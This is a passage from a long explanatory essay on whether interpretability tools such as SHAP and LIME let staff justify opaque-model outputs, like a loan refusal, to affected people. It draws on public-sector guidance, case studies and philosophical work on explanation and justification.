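# Judging whether an interpretability tool lets its users justify algorithmic outputs to the people affected

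## The question, the people involved and a running example

Lenders, benefits agencies, employers and hospitals use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a payment, a job interview or a treatment. Such a model takes facts about a person as inputs and returns an output, often a score, which a member of staff considers when making or confirming a decision. Some of these models are so complex that nobody, including their builders, can follow how the inputs led to the output. Organisations that use them often add an interpretability tool, a separate method that produces information about how the outputs arise. Evaluating the tool means finding out whether that information is good enough to help the member of staff both decide on evidence and give the person affected a sound and reasonable account of the result.

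David Leslie (2019) put the question in roughly this form for public-sector teams in Britain in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*. He wrote the guide at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, and it became the government's official guidance on the subject.

### Opaque models and the officials who answer for them

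A model is interpretable when a person can follow its workings. The simplest case in the guide is the linear regression y = a + bx + ε, where x is the only input, y is the quantity to predict, a and b are fixed numbers and ε is an error term. The value of b determines how far, and in which direction, the prediction moves when x changes. The relation is linear, so equal changes in x always have equal effects. It is also monotonic, meaning that the prediction never reverses direction. If an employer selects on an exam score, for example, a candidate with a lower score cannot get the job ahead of one with a higher score, other things being equal. The model also has few enough parts for one person to keep in mind. With ten thousand inputs, the regression would still be linear, but no reader could say what each input contributes. Leslie therefore treats interpretability as a matter of degree,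 which depends on the reader as well as on the model.

Opaque models, or "black boxes", are models whose inner workings and rationale people cannot access or understand. Neural networks are the familiar example, but random forests, which pool the results of many decision trees, are also opaque. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt distinguishes between models whose internals an observer cannot access and models whose internals an observer can fully access but finds too complicated to follow. A better contract with the supplier can give a buyer access to a model, but it won't make the model less complicated.

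Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, distinguish AI systems that experts can inspect from those they cannot. The first group includes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families in a Pennsylvania county from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It is a logistic regression, so auditors can read its coefficients to see which variables raise a score. The researchers find that when a public body uses a system experts cannot inspect, officials struggle to check that the model's logic meets legal requirements, citizens lack the means to challenge a decision, and any explanation offered only approximates what the model did.

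An official who decides unaided has reasons, good or bad, and can state them. With an opaque score, the official must still answer for the decision but does not know the reasons behind the score. Even overriding the score is hard to do well. Suppose an applicant shows a loan officer proof that a large debt will be cleared next month. If the score already reflects that fact in some form, giving it extra weight counts it twice; if not, ignoring it throws away evidence. Without information about how the score was produced, the officer cannot tell which mistake they risk making.

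The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had this structure. From 2013 the tax authorities used an algorithmic system to pick out claims that might be fraudulent, and a civil servant had to review each person it flagged. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the reviewers received no information about why a risk score was high. Lacking Dutch nationality raised a person's score, and a reviewer who could see this would have had grounds to object. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and those who asked what they had done wrong went years without an answer. EDRi, a digital rights group, attributes this partly to the civil servants not knowing either, in its summary *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*.

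### A loan refusal, and who needs what

In this report's invented running example, a lender's opaque model scores each applicant from 0 to 1, with higher scores for better credit risks. The lender's rule is to approve applicants who score 0.50 or above. One applicant, with a low income and high debt, scores 0.42. A loan officer sees the score and an interpretability tool's output. The officer must confirm or override the refusal and explain the result to the applicant.

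Many real lenders would avoid this position. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* that standards of justification in financial services largely require transparent models for credit decisions. It found that some banks and insurers use opaque models only in the background, to benchmark or improve the interpretable models they use with customers. Both the ICO and Leslie advise teams to consider an interpretable model before an opaque one. A team with a good interpretability tool should still ask whether it needs an opaque model. The case for one is strongest with images, speech or video, where there can be millions of inputs. A lender working from a few dozen financial facts may find that case hard to make.

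Leslie sets out the people around a risk-assessment system, with their aims and the knowledge that a team can expect of them. Applied to the loan, the main roles look like this:

| Role | In the loan case | What they need | Likely knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementer | The loan officer | Grounds for a fair decision that fits this applicant, and reasons to state | Average technical, high domain |
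| Affected person | The applicant | A decision that makes sense, and knowledge of what might change it | Low to average technical, average domain |
| Advocate | A debt adviser or lawyer | Enough detail to protect the applicant's interests and explain events to them | Average technical, high domain |
| System operator | The lender's technician | Evidence that the model and tool run as designed, and answers for the officer | High technical, average domain |

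Leslie treats the exchange between implementer and affected person as the primary relationship, and he wants it to be a dialogue in which the implementer can answer questions. The implementer depends on the system operator. For example, a loan officer who does not know whether the tool's output is reliable for self-employed applicants can ask only the operator.

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) uses "implementers" differently from Leslie, to mean the people who build a system. It splits the work of Leslie's implementer between "operators", who handle the system directly, and "executors", who make the decisions. The split can matter because the person who explains a decision may have had little say in it. In the paper's loan scenario, customer-facing staff talk to the applicant, but senior employees have already fixed the business logic. The loan officer in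 the invented case can override a refusal, but somebody else chose the 0.50 threshold that an applicant might ask about.

Tomsett and colleagues also point out that these people want different things. The applicant would like to know how to get a better score, but the lender may worry that applicants who know too much will game the model. Judging whether the tool is good therefore requires specifying for whom and for what purpose.

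### Three questions to ask of a tool

Leslie tells teams to ask three things of any interpretability tool they consider:

1. What explanatory resources will it give users and implementers, so that they can exercise better-informed, evidence-based judgement and offer affected people "plausible, sound, and reasonable accounts" of the logic behind an output?
2. Will those resources help to give affected people a sufficient understanding of the outcome?
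3. How, if at all, might the resources mislead or confuse?

Explanatory resources are everything the tool supplies to reason with, including scores, rules, comparisons with other cases, estimates of error, and instructions for reading all of these. The opening question is whether they support both judgement and accounts, and a tool can support one without the other. A warning that the model was trained on few applicants like this one gives the loan officer a reason to distrust the 0.42, but no way to explain the low score to the applicant. If the tool instead supplies two reasons, "low income, high debt", the officer has something to say but no help in judging whether the score deserves any weight.

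Leslie sets no threshold for "sufficient" and ties the standard to the use and the field. The information an applicant needs also depends on what they want to do. An applicant who wants to correct a wrong debt figure needs to know which figure the lender used, while one who wants to apply again next year needs to know what would have to change.

"Plausible" is the word in the set most likely to mislead, because an account can be plausible and false. The question about misleading resources guards against this. In its later checklist, the ICO is stricter and asks for accounts that are "plausible, accurate, and easily understandable". It also asks organisations to recognise that a tool will not give a full picture of an opaque model, and to make that limit clear to implementers and affected people. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining AI in practice* describes the guidance containing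 this checklist as good practice rather than a statutory code.

### Four levels of explanation, and two scopes

Leslie argues that AI systems do things that require reasoning when people do them, so explaining an output means making it intelligible as if a reasoning person had produced it. He says human reasoning works on four levels. An explanation can succeed on one level and fail on another, so a full answer to the applicant would have to address all four.

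The logical level concerns the formal steps. Every model is a closed set of computable operations, so even a neural network with a hundred million parameters is completely transparent in this narrow sense. The lender's technician can rerun the arithmetic and get 0.42 again, which confirms that the computer worked, but the applicant learns nothing from it.

A semantic explanation describes what the parts of the model do, as in "High debt lowered this score more than low income did." Complex models are opaque at this level because the effect of one input depends on the values of many others. Interpretability tools mostly work at this level.

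The social level restores the everyday meaning of the inputs, which the model received only as two numbers. "High debt" might be a loan for a nursing course, and "low income" might reflect the year spent on it. The loan officer can find out what the numbers stand for in this applicant's life.

At the moral level, the question is whether the result is acceptable. An example from Rystrøm and colleagues shows that readable logic does not settle this. A hand-written rule that refuses benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months is easy to read, but it may discriminate against women who took maternity leave. It is a separate question whether reasons of this kind justify a decision or only explain how it was made.

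In Leslie's account, the technical explanation supports the social one, which in turn supplies the basis for moral judgement. An error about what the model did therefore undermines both the social explanation and the moral judgement, and even a tool that works flawlessly on the semantic level leaves the officer with much to do. Leslie drafted a standard disclaimer for implementers that makes the same point on statistical grounds, stating that the results rest on data about populations and do not refer to the individual's actual circumstances. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a study of credit scoring, likewise leaves it to the human operator to present technical results in a form that lets people act on them.

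Explanations differ in scope as well as level. A local explanation covers a single output, such as this applicant's score of 0.42. It need not retrace every step, and Mittelstadt notes that identifying one critically influential input can be enough. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all its outputs, such as how much debt matters to scores in general and whether it matters more for people on low incomes. It is harder to get right because it has to be simple enough for people to grasp but complex enough to capture what the model does.

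Leslie recommends thinking "local-first", arguing that explanations of specific results matter most for responsible use. That seems right for the applicant. The loan officer also needs some explanation of the model's overall behaviour, since only that shows whether it treats similar applicants alike. Inferring one kind of explanation from the other is risky. "Debt usually lowers scores" does not entail "your debt lowered your score", because in a model with many interactions the general pattern can fail in a particular case. The next applicant also cannot rely on a rule inferred from one refusal.

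### A chain that can break at any link

*Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) summarises two similar accounts of how explanation is supposed to work, one by Langer and colleagues and one by Hoffman and colleagues. In both, a method supplies explanatory information that helps a person understand, and that understanding helps to meet the person's goals. When a loan is refused, both the loan officer and the applicant need to understand the decision, so the information passes from the model to the tool, then to the officer, and then to the applicant.

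Each link can fail while the others hold. Suppose the tool names debt as the main reason for the 0.42 when the model relied on the applicant's postcode. The officer could read the output correctly and explain it clearly, and the applicant could understand the explanation, but it would still be false. In a second case, the tool is right about the debt, but the officer takes "largest factor" to mean that paying off the debt would secure the loan. In a third, the tool is right and the officer understands it, but the applicant receives a letter stating only that the application did not meet the lender's criteria.

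These failures can look identical from the outside. In November 2019 an entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card, a credit card underwritten by Goldman Sachs, had offered him a limit 20 times his wife's, and that a customer service agent could not explain the difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 New York applications that produced no evidence of unlawful discrimination. When the regulator asked, the bank could name the factors behind its decision for every person who had complained to the department, including credit score, indebtedness, income and missed payments. The Dutch parents also got no explanation, but in their case the reviewers had no reasons to pass on. A better interpretability tool might have helped those reviewers. It would have changed little at the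 bank, which needed to give its customer service agents the reasons it already had.

Testing only the end of the chain is therefore a poor way to judge a tool. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, argue that explanation systems are modular and that evaluators should test the modules separately as well as together. Evaluators need mainly algorithmic tests to check whether the tool's output is true of the model, and studies with people to check whether they can use what they see. Neither kind of test can replace the other, since an explanation can falsely convince readers that they understand the model, and an applicant's satisfaction is no evidence that the tool was right. Sokol and Vogt add that the quality of the model can distort the results. If the lender's model predicts repayment poorly, an accurate tool will produce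 reasons that seem odd to the loan officer, who may well blame the tool.

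## What it takes to justify an output

An applicant refused a loan after scoring 0.42 may ask the loan officer how the system arrived at that score and why the refusal is right. An explanation describes how an output came about, so it answers only the first question. The second requires a justification, which gives reasons why the output, or the decision based on it, is acceptable. Since interpretability tools produce explanations, whether a tool helps the officer justify a refusal depends on what a justification must contain and which parts of it an explanation can provide.

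### Explaining and justifying

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses a loan refusal to illustrate the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it. A bank tells an applicant that their income is too low to cover the instalments safely. This explains the refusal, but the applicant may still wonder who decided what counts as too low. The bank starts to justify the refusal when it adds that its credit policy protects borrowers from risks they cannot bear, that the income threshold rests on statistical models and regulatory guidelines, and that it will reassess people near the threshold when they have newer income data. The distinction draws partly on Henin and Le Métayer, who work on ways of contesting algorithmic decisions. They hold that an explanation describes the system, while a justification judges the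 outcome by an outside standard, such as a law or an ethical norm.

Górski makes a similar distinction in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, between the context of discovery (how someone arrives at a decision) and the context of justification (the reasons they offer for it). Judges aren't expected to describe what happened in their brains when they reached a decision. But a judge who follows an expert witness's opinion still has to do more than note that the expert has settled the matter. Górski expects the same of a bank that relies on a credit score. It should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them in an argument. Neither "The system scored you 0.42" nor a list of numerical weights would meet that standard.

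*Argumentation and explanation in the law* distinguishes justifying a decision from explaining it by the speaker's purpose rather than by the content of the reasons. People justify a decision when they support it with reasons they endorse, and explain it when they report reasons that somebody else endorses. The same sentence can therefore justify or explain. A debt adviser who says "Your debts were too high for your income" is explaining the lender's refusal. If the loan officer says it, the applicant will assume that the officer endorses that reason. An officer who has only the tool's output, and no view on whether the debts made this loan a bad risk, can only report the reason, as the adviser does.

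Some of the things applicants want to do with an account require a justification of the decision. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) point out in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people need to know a decision's rationale, as well as understand the system, to contest it. Muralidharan and Savulescu go further and argue that understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct does more for contestability, planning and procedural fairness than openness about the algorithm's inner workings.

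### Justifying a model and justifying one refusal

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) use "justification" more broadly, to mean whether it is defensible to use a model at all on the whole population it will score. They divide this into an epistemic part, which concerns reliability, and a moral part, which includes fairness and legitimacy.

Developers usually establish reliability by testing the model on cases it was not trained on. If there are enough test cases, and future applicants resemble the people in them, the error rate in the test is a good estimate of the error rate in use. Testing does not require inspecting the model's inner workings, so on this approach its opacity does not affect its reliability. Few applicants have the statistical expertise this work requires, so Huang and Grote describe a division of labour in which experts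 produce the evidence and the public is entitled to an assurance that the evidence exists and meets proper standards.

A model can pass such tests and still be hard to defend, because it may predict the wrong thing. Huang and Grote mention models that used health costs as a measure of health needs, and a school's past results as a guide to an individual pupil's grades. A lender's model might likewise predict missed payments very well, but if the lender's policy is about whether people can afford their loans, the model could miss those who pay on time by going without heating.

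Dishaw (2025), whom Huang and Grote cite as an opponent, holds that a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision. This is closer to what the applicant is asking. Suppose the model is reliable and fair, but the debt on file belongs to someone else with the same name. The lender is justified in using the model but not in refusing this applicant. A lender can also be justified in a refusal but not in using the model, as when it uses an untested model and turns away someone any careful lender would have refused.

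Among other tasks, Leslie asks public bodies to show that the process of design and use was ethical, fair and safe throughout, and to justify the specific outcome by weighing the explanation of that outcome against the same criteria. The two demands do not really conflict, since the evidence about the model can serve as one premise in the argument about the applicant.

### The refusal set out as an argument

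The philosopher Stephen Toulmin devised a layout for arguments that shows where such a premise belongs. Data support a claim. A warrant is the general rule that permits the step from the data to the claim, and backing supports that rule. A qualifier states how firmly the claim follows, and rebuttals are the conditions under which it would fail. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) applies the layout to institutions' records of their decisions. In these records, the evidence is the data, the rule is the warrant, the authority behind the rule is the backing, and the stated limits of the decision are the qualifier.

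A loan refusal involves two arguments. The first is that the applicant is a poor credit risk, given facts about them, and the second is that the lender should refuse the loan because of that risk. The table shows what each argument needs and who or what can supply it.

| Part | From the applicant's facts to a poor risk | From the poor risk to a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Case file: income and debt figures that are correct and current | Model: the score of 0.42 |
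| Warrant | Tool: which facts lowered the score. Validation: whether people with such facts really repay less often | Policy: refuse applicants who score below 0.50 |
| Backing | Validation: repayment records of comparable borrowers | Policy: why the line is at 0.50 and not lower |
| Qualifier | Validation: how often scores near 0.42 turn out wrong | Policy: how much discretion the officer has |
| Rebuttal | Case file and applicant: for example, proof that a large debt will be cleared next month | Policy: the exceptions it allows |

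A typical interpretability tool fills part of one cell. It can show that debt lowered this score more than income did, which helps the officer identify the generalisation the model applied. It cannot show that the debt figure is correct or that the generalisation is true. A badly trained model could lower scores for debt even if people with debts like these repay no less often than others.

The backing for a refusal may be weaker than it looks. A lender observes repayment only from people it lent to. If it has always refused applicants who score below 0.50, it has little direct evidence about how they would have behaved, and its impressive test results come mostly from people who scored higher. The overall error rate doesn't help much with the qualifier either, because the model may be less accurate near the threshold, or for self-employed applicants, than it is on average. To say how sure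 the lender is, an officer needs figures for cases like this one.

Rebuttals have to come largely from the applicant, who knows things that nobody recorded. In an invented dialogue from Tajouri and colleagues, the lender cites expert opinion that people with more than two recent defaults are likely to default again. The applicant replies that a short illness caused the defaults and that every repayment since has been on time. The lender concedes that the generalisation may not hold in this case and offers a review. The applicant could make that reply only because the lender had stated its generalisation instead of just saying that the score was too low.

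The institution is responsible for the remaining cells. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, lists what a bank might tell a refused customer: where its data came from, why its modelling assumptions are sound, how often it wrongly refuses or approves applicants, why its threshold is reasonable, and what it did to prevent discrimination. Nearly all of this is backing or qualification, and the bank could write most of it before anyone applies.

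Some tools aim to cover more of the argument. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes Henin and Le Métayer's Algocate as an interactive tool that generates evidence for and against a decision by reference to norms. Such a tool can only be as good as the norms people give it, so the lender would still have to decide on its policy and defend it.

An ordinary tool is sometimes more useful for defeating a justification than for building one. If it shows that the applicant's postcode lowered the score more than anything else, the warrant becomes "people from this postcode repay less often". The officer may well be unwilling to defend that, and has grounds to escalate the case, which the score alone did not provide.

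### Reasons, causes and postcodes

The postcode is also a problem for Leslie, who tells implementers that the factors behind a statistical result are "not 'causes' of it" but reasons that support its conclusion. Because these reasons are presented as valid, people may criticise them and demand better ones.

The factors are causes of the score in an ordinary sense. If you change the debt figure and run the model again, the score changes. Leslie's claim is more defensible if it means that the factors need not cause anything in the applicant's life. A model can use debt to predict default even if debt doesn't cause default, since something else, such as unstable work, might cause both.

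*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) uses a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moves an agent to act, whether or not it is a good one. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the act. The nearest thing a model has to a motivating reason is an input that drives its output, and that input may or may not also be a normative reason for the output.

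For a factor to serve as a reason for refusing this applicant, three things have to be true of it:

- It made a difference to the score.
- It is evidence about whether people like this applicant repay.
- The lender may properly act on it.

High debt can meet all three conditions. A postcode may affect the score and even predict repayment, but fail on propriety because it stands in for ethnicity or class. Binns reports that online lenders have looked at how fast people scroll through a website and whether they capitalise correctly, because both correlate with creditworthiness. Many people would hesitate to call poor capitalisation a reason to refuse a loan, especially if the applicant has dyslexia. Each condition needs its own check. Tests of the tool bear on whether the factor made a difference, validation on whether it is evidence, and law and policy on whether the lender may use it.

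Leslie's claim therefore works better as an instruction than as a description. An officer who assumes that every listed factor is already a reason will present the postcode to the applicant as a justification. The officer will avoid this mistake by first asking whether each factor should count as a reason.

Babic and colleagues think the reasons in a justification need not be the ones that actually drove the output. They compare justification to an appeal in an American federal court, where the appellate judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not investigate what really moved the trial judge. The trial judge may be a former prosecutor who is too ready to believe the police, but the appeal concerns the opinion as written. They add that people often don't know their own real motives. On their view, an explanation has to supply motivating reasons, which tools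 added after the fact cannot do, whereas a justification needs only normative reasons.

There are strong arguments against accepting good reasons alone from a lender. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company whose system rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood, which the company says it does to support the local economy. That is a good reason, but it may be a cover for excluding poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. If good reasons were enough, the company would have justified itself even if it were a cover. The legal comparison also supports a stricter rule than it first seems to, because a trial judge commits to the stated reasons at the time of the decision. Brandes notes that American courts hold public agencies to the grounds they gave when they acted and distrust reasons supplied later.

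Comparing applicants shows the harm in giving a substitute reason. Suppose the lender refused someone because of their postcode but told them it was because of their debt. Another person with the same income and debt, living elsewhere, gets the loan. The stated reason did not decide either case, and an applicant who spends two years paying off debts because of it may be refused again. So an account of a single refusal needs reasons that are good and that also made a difference. This is more reasonable to ask of a lender than of a judge, because a lender can rerun its model with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a judge's mind.

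### Whether anyone owes the applicant an account

All this assumes that the lender owes the applicant reasons. Vredenburgh (2022), in an influential defence of a right to explanation, bases it on informed self-advocacy, which is roughly the ability to represent one's interests to an institution and to pursue them within it. Contesting a decision is central to this, and so is finding one's way through an institution's rules. An argument from that starting point needs something like these premises:

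1. People have a strong interest in being able to speak up for themselves to institutions that make important decisions about them, and to plan around those institutions' rules.
2. They cannot do so without knowing the reasons for the decisions.
3. Institutions can provide the reasons at a cost that is reasonable given what is at stake.

If all three hold, the institutions owe people reasons. Most of the dispute is about whether they do hold.

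Some of Vredenburgh's critics want a right to explanation but think that self-advocacy is too weak to justify it. Huang and Grote place Dishaw in this group, together with Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025). Grant, Behrends and Basl start from the duties of consideration that decision-makers owe to the people they decide about. These duties concern what decision-makers know as well as what they do. Starting from these duties matters for applicants who have no wish to argue, because their claim to reasons looks weak on the self-advocacy view. If the duty is the officer's, the officer still has to know that the refusal rests on relevant considerations. A tool that produces polished letters for applicants but doesn't show the officer what the refusal rests on does not help the officer fulfil that duty.

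Both views leave open what kind of reason is adequate, and Binns takes up that question. He defines accountability as an obligation to justify one's conduct to somebody, with a possible sanction if they find the justification inadequate. In his example, a bank might cite the past successes of its machine learning methods, the scientific rigour of its test or even divine providence. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's own standards settle what is adequate, but if the applicant's standards do, anyone with unusual standards can veto a sound decision. Binns proposes public reason, the idea in political philosophy that those who exercise power over others must justify it by principles that all reasonable people can share. Philosophers developed it mainly for the state, and they disagree about whether it binds private bodies such as banks and about what the shared principles are.

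Even an incomplete standard of this kind has an advantage over asking whether the applicant is persuaded. Tajouri and colleagues treat the recipient's acceptance as a large part of the aim of justification, and their study of university admissions in France shows how hard it is to get. The designers of the national platform, Parcoursup, consider it fully compliant with the law. Many rejected students believe that good marks should earn a place on the course of their choice, so legal compliance does not answer their complaint, and there are around 23,000 formal appeals a year. The universities owe these students better reasons than the standardised replies they often send. But acceptance cannot be the test of a justification, because people may accept a plausible falsehood and reject an honest refusal. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers use a better test, which is whether a reasonable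 person could accept the reasons while still disliking the outcome.

#### The double-standard objection

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) suspect that people ask more of algorithms than they have ever asked of humans. Loan officers also have biases they cannot see, and the reasons they give may not be the ones behind their decisions. On this view, a society that accepts this from loan officers has no clear reason to demand full transparency from a model.

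This seems right as an objection to publishing source code or numerical weights, and Górski makes the same point with the remark about neurons. It is a much weaker objection to a demand for reasons. People do expect a human official to say why they refused a claim, to answer questions about it and to change their mind when the facts turn out to be wrong. Zerilli and colleagues accept this, since they want algorithms to provide the kind of reasons that people give one another. There is also some case for asking more of a model than of an individual, because a flaw in a shared model affects everyone the lender scores, whereas one officer's prejudice affects only that officer's applicants.

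#### Reliability as a substitute

A more radical reply is that applicants do not need reasons if the model is good enough. Babic and colleagues, drawing on the bioethicist Alex John London, give the example of paracetamol. Scientists do not fully understand how it relieves pain, but people trust it because they trust clinical trials and the regulators who approve medicines. If testing and sound institutions can justify relying on such a drug, they might also justify relying on a credit model.

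Models with excellent test results do sometimes fail in use, because the population has changed or because the model relied on something irrelevant in its training data. These failures do not show that explanations are the remedy. Huang and Grote cite researchers who think that cleaner data and automatic warnings about unfamiliar cases would catch them more efficiently.

The comparison with medicine fails when nobody can check whether a decision was right. Someone who takes paracetamol finds out within the hour whether it worked, and can stop taking it. When a lender refuses an applicant, neither of them learns whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, so nobody discovers a mistaken refusal. Reliability also describes how a model performs over many cases. If a model is right in 95 cases out of 100, that figure doesn't help the people in the other five show that the model was wrong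 about them.

Most defenders of reliability accept that it is not enough on its own to justify using an algorithm's output. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a reliable medical algorithm gives doctors grounds to believe its results even if it is opaque, but they deny that this is enough to justify acting on them. Babic and colleagues require a model to be justifiable as well as reliable, meaning that there is an acceptable ethical case for how its benefits and harms are distributed among people.

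They also offer a thought experiment against relying on transparency. A simple algorithm allocates donated organs fairly, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Everyone can understand the algorithm, and understanding it makes them trust it less. This shows that transparency is not sufficient for trust, but people found the flaw because they could see it. Had the algorithm been opaque, the rule would have affected few patients and might hardly have changed any measure of overall performance. The example is therefore a fairly good argument for using explanations to find arbitrary reasons that reliability tests would miss.

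#### The institutional critiques

Taylor (2024) and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) object to a right to explanation on behalf of institutions. In Huang and Grote's summary, they argue that it would require far more transparency than current standards in service industries, public policy or even the best scientific practice, so its target should be thoroughly revised or the right abandoned. Taylor adds that the explanations available for algorithms may be insensitive to context or miss what made the difference. Grote and Paulo (2025) doubt that lay people could use these explanations, since interpreting them correctly takes statistical skill and knowledge of the field. The objection that the right demands too much challenges the third premise above, while the other objections cast doubt on whether tools can supply the reasons people need under the second premise.

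A counterfactual explanation, such as "with £5,000 more income you would have got the loan", takes little computing power and does not require anyone to look inside the model. This partly addresses the complaint about the resources explanations require, and most people understand such an explanation at once. But it does little to justify the decision. *Transparency as design publicity* observes that counterfactuals take for granted that the model's decisions are normatively appropriate. The applicant learns what income would have been enough, but not why that threshold is justified.

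Most of a justification is not technical, which is a better answer to the worry about cost. The lender needs a credit policy, a record of how it validated the model and an accurate case file even if it never explains a decision. The added expense comes from putting these into plain words and giving officers time to discuss them. This expense is significant when there are thousands of refusals, as the French universities found, but justifying the same number of human decisions would add it too.

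The complaints about quality are harder to dismiss, because they concern which facts moved the score, and only the tool can supply that part of the argument. If tools get this wrong, institutions cannot give applicants the justification they owe them. Taylor might conclude that institutions never owed it. One could equally conclude that institutions should not use an opaque model for the decision. Which conclusion is better depends on what they would lose by using a simpler model, and a lender might lose very little.

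## What each kind of tool tells its user, and how it is misread

The loan officer needs to know which facts about the applicant affected the score. SHAP, LIME, Anchors and counterfactual explanations are four widely used methods for finding out. All of them can work without access to the model's internals. They feed the model altered versions of the applicant's data, collect the scores and summarise them. Each method's summary supports a different statement about the refusal, and users are tempted to claim more than it supports.

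### SHAP: sharing out a gap in scores

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each input feature an attribution, a number expressing its share in one output. SHAP builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint cost among the people who incurred it. SHAP applies this rule to divide the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score among the features.

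To measure what a feature contributes, the tool has to leave it out. Most models cannot run with a blank, so the tool puts another value in its place. In the simplest version, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Baseline Shapley, that value comes from a single reference case. Suppose the lender's reference applicant has a higher income and less debt than the real one and matches them on everything else. The technician scores every combination:

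| Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 0.60 | Approve |
| Applicant's (low) | Reference | 0.55 | Approve |
| Reference | Applicant's (high) | 0.53 | Approve |
| Applicant's (low) | Applicant's (high) | 0.42 | Refuse |

Low income lowers the score by 0.05 when debt is at the reference level, but by 0.11 when debt is high. The Shapley value averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could change, so income's Shapley value is (−0.05 − 0.11) / 2 = −0.08. Debt's is (−0.07 − 0.13) / 2 = −0.10. They add up to −0.18, the change in the score from 0.60 to 0.42.

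For any number of features, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 30 features there are over a billion combinations to score, so the software usually scores only a sample of them or uses shortcuts suited to a particular type of model.

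Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only way to write a score as a sum of attributions that has three properties: the attributions add up to the score, a feature missing from the case gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

With these results the officer can say, "Compared with our reference applicant, you scored 0.18 lower. The method attributes 0.10 of that to your debt and 0.08 to your income." The table does not support the tempting conclusion, "Your debt was the main reason we refused you." Debt lowered the score more, but the applicant is asking about the refusal, which took both the high debt and the low income. With the reference value for either one, the applicant would have got the loan. If the technician repeats the Shapley calculation on the decision, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal,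 income and debt get −0.5 each.

The attributions also do not show how far the score would rise if a feature were corrected. Correcting the debt would raise it by 0.13, not 0.10, and correcting the income would raise it by 0.11, not 0.08. Together, the two features lower the score by 0.06 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value splits that 0.06 evenly between them. An officer who sees only the two attributions cannot tell that there is a combined effect. But that effect may be what most needs questioning, for example if a nursing course explains both the debt and the year of low income.

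Attributions also depend on the reference. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who has the reference income but the same high debt, perhaps because most of its applicants are recent graduates. The reference score is then 0.53, and income gets an attribution of −0.11, while debt gets zero because it is the same in both cases. The model and the applicant are unchanged, but income now appears to be the only factor that lowered the score. Both calculations are correct, so an officer who quotes an attribution without naming the reference has left out information needed to interpret it.

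Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the uniqueness proof for Shapley values fixes the attributions only once somebody has decided what leaving a feature out means. Some versions average the model's output over many reference cases. Others average only over people who share the applicant's remaining features, and these can credit a feature that the model never uses but that is correlated with one it does use. In their diabetes example, a linear model ignored seven of its ten inputs, yet this second kind of averaging gave all seven a non-zero attribution. A lender using it might tell an applicant that their postcode counted against them even though the model never used it.

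A zero can also mislead. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) includes a case in which height and weight get zero because the person's values equal the reference values. A zero for ethnicity may likewise mean only that the applicant and the reference applicant have the same ethnicity.

These differences also occur outside textbook cases. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley attribution on the same models and data. The versions fell into families that ranked features differently, and the one that used zero for every reference value differed from those that drew the values from real data. Participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, found some versions much clearer than others, even though the screen layout was identical, but no version made their decisions more accurate. A lender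 can therefore change the reasons its officers give by changing a default setting in the software.

### LIME: a simple formula for similar cases

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different approach with LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME does not try to share out the score. It looks for a simple formula that behaves like the model for cases close to the applicant's. The tool works in four steps:

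1. It generates many altered versions of the applicant's data.
2. It runs the model on each of them.
3. It gives each version a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. It fits a linear formula with only a few features to the weighted results.

The fitting step minimises Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², where z is an altered case, f is the model, g is the simple formula and π(z) is its weight. Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight to exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance from the applicant and σ is a width somebody has to choose. With a small width, only very similar cases count.

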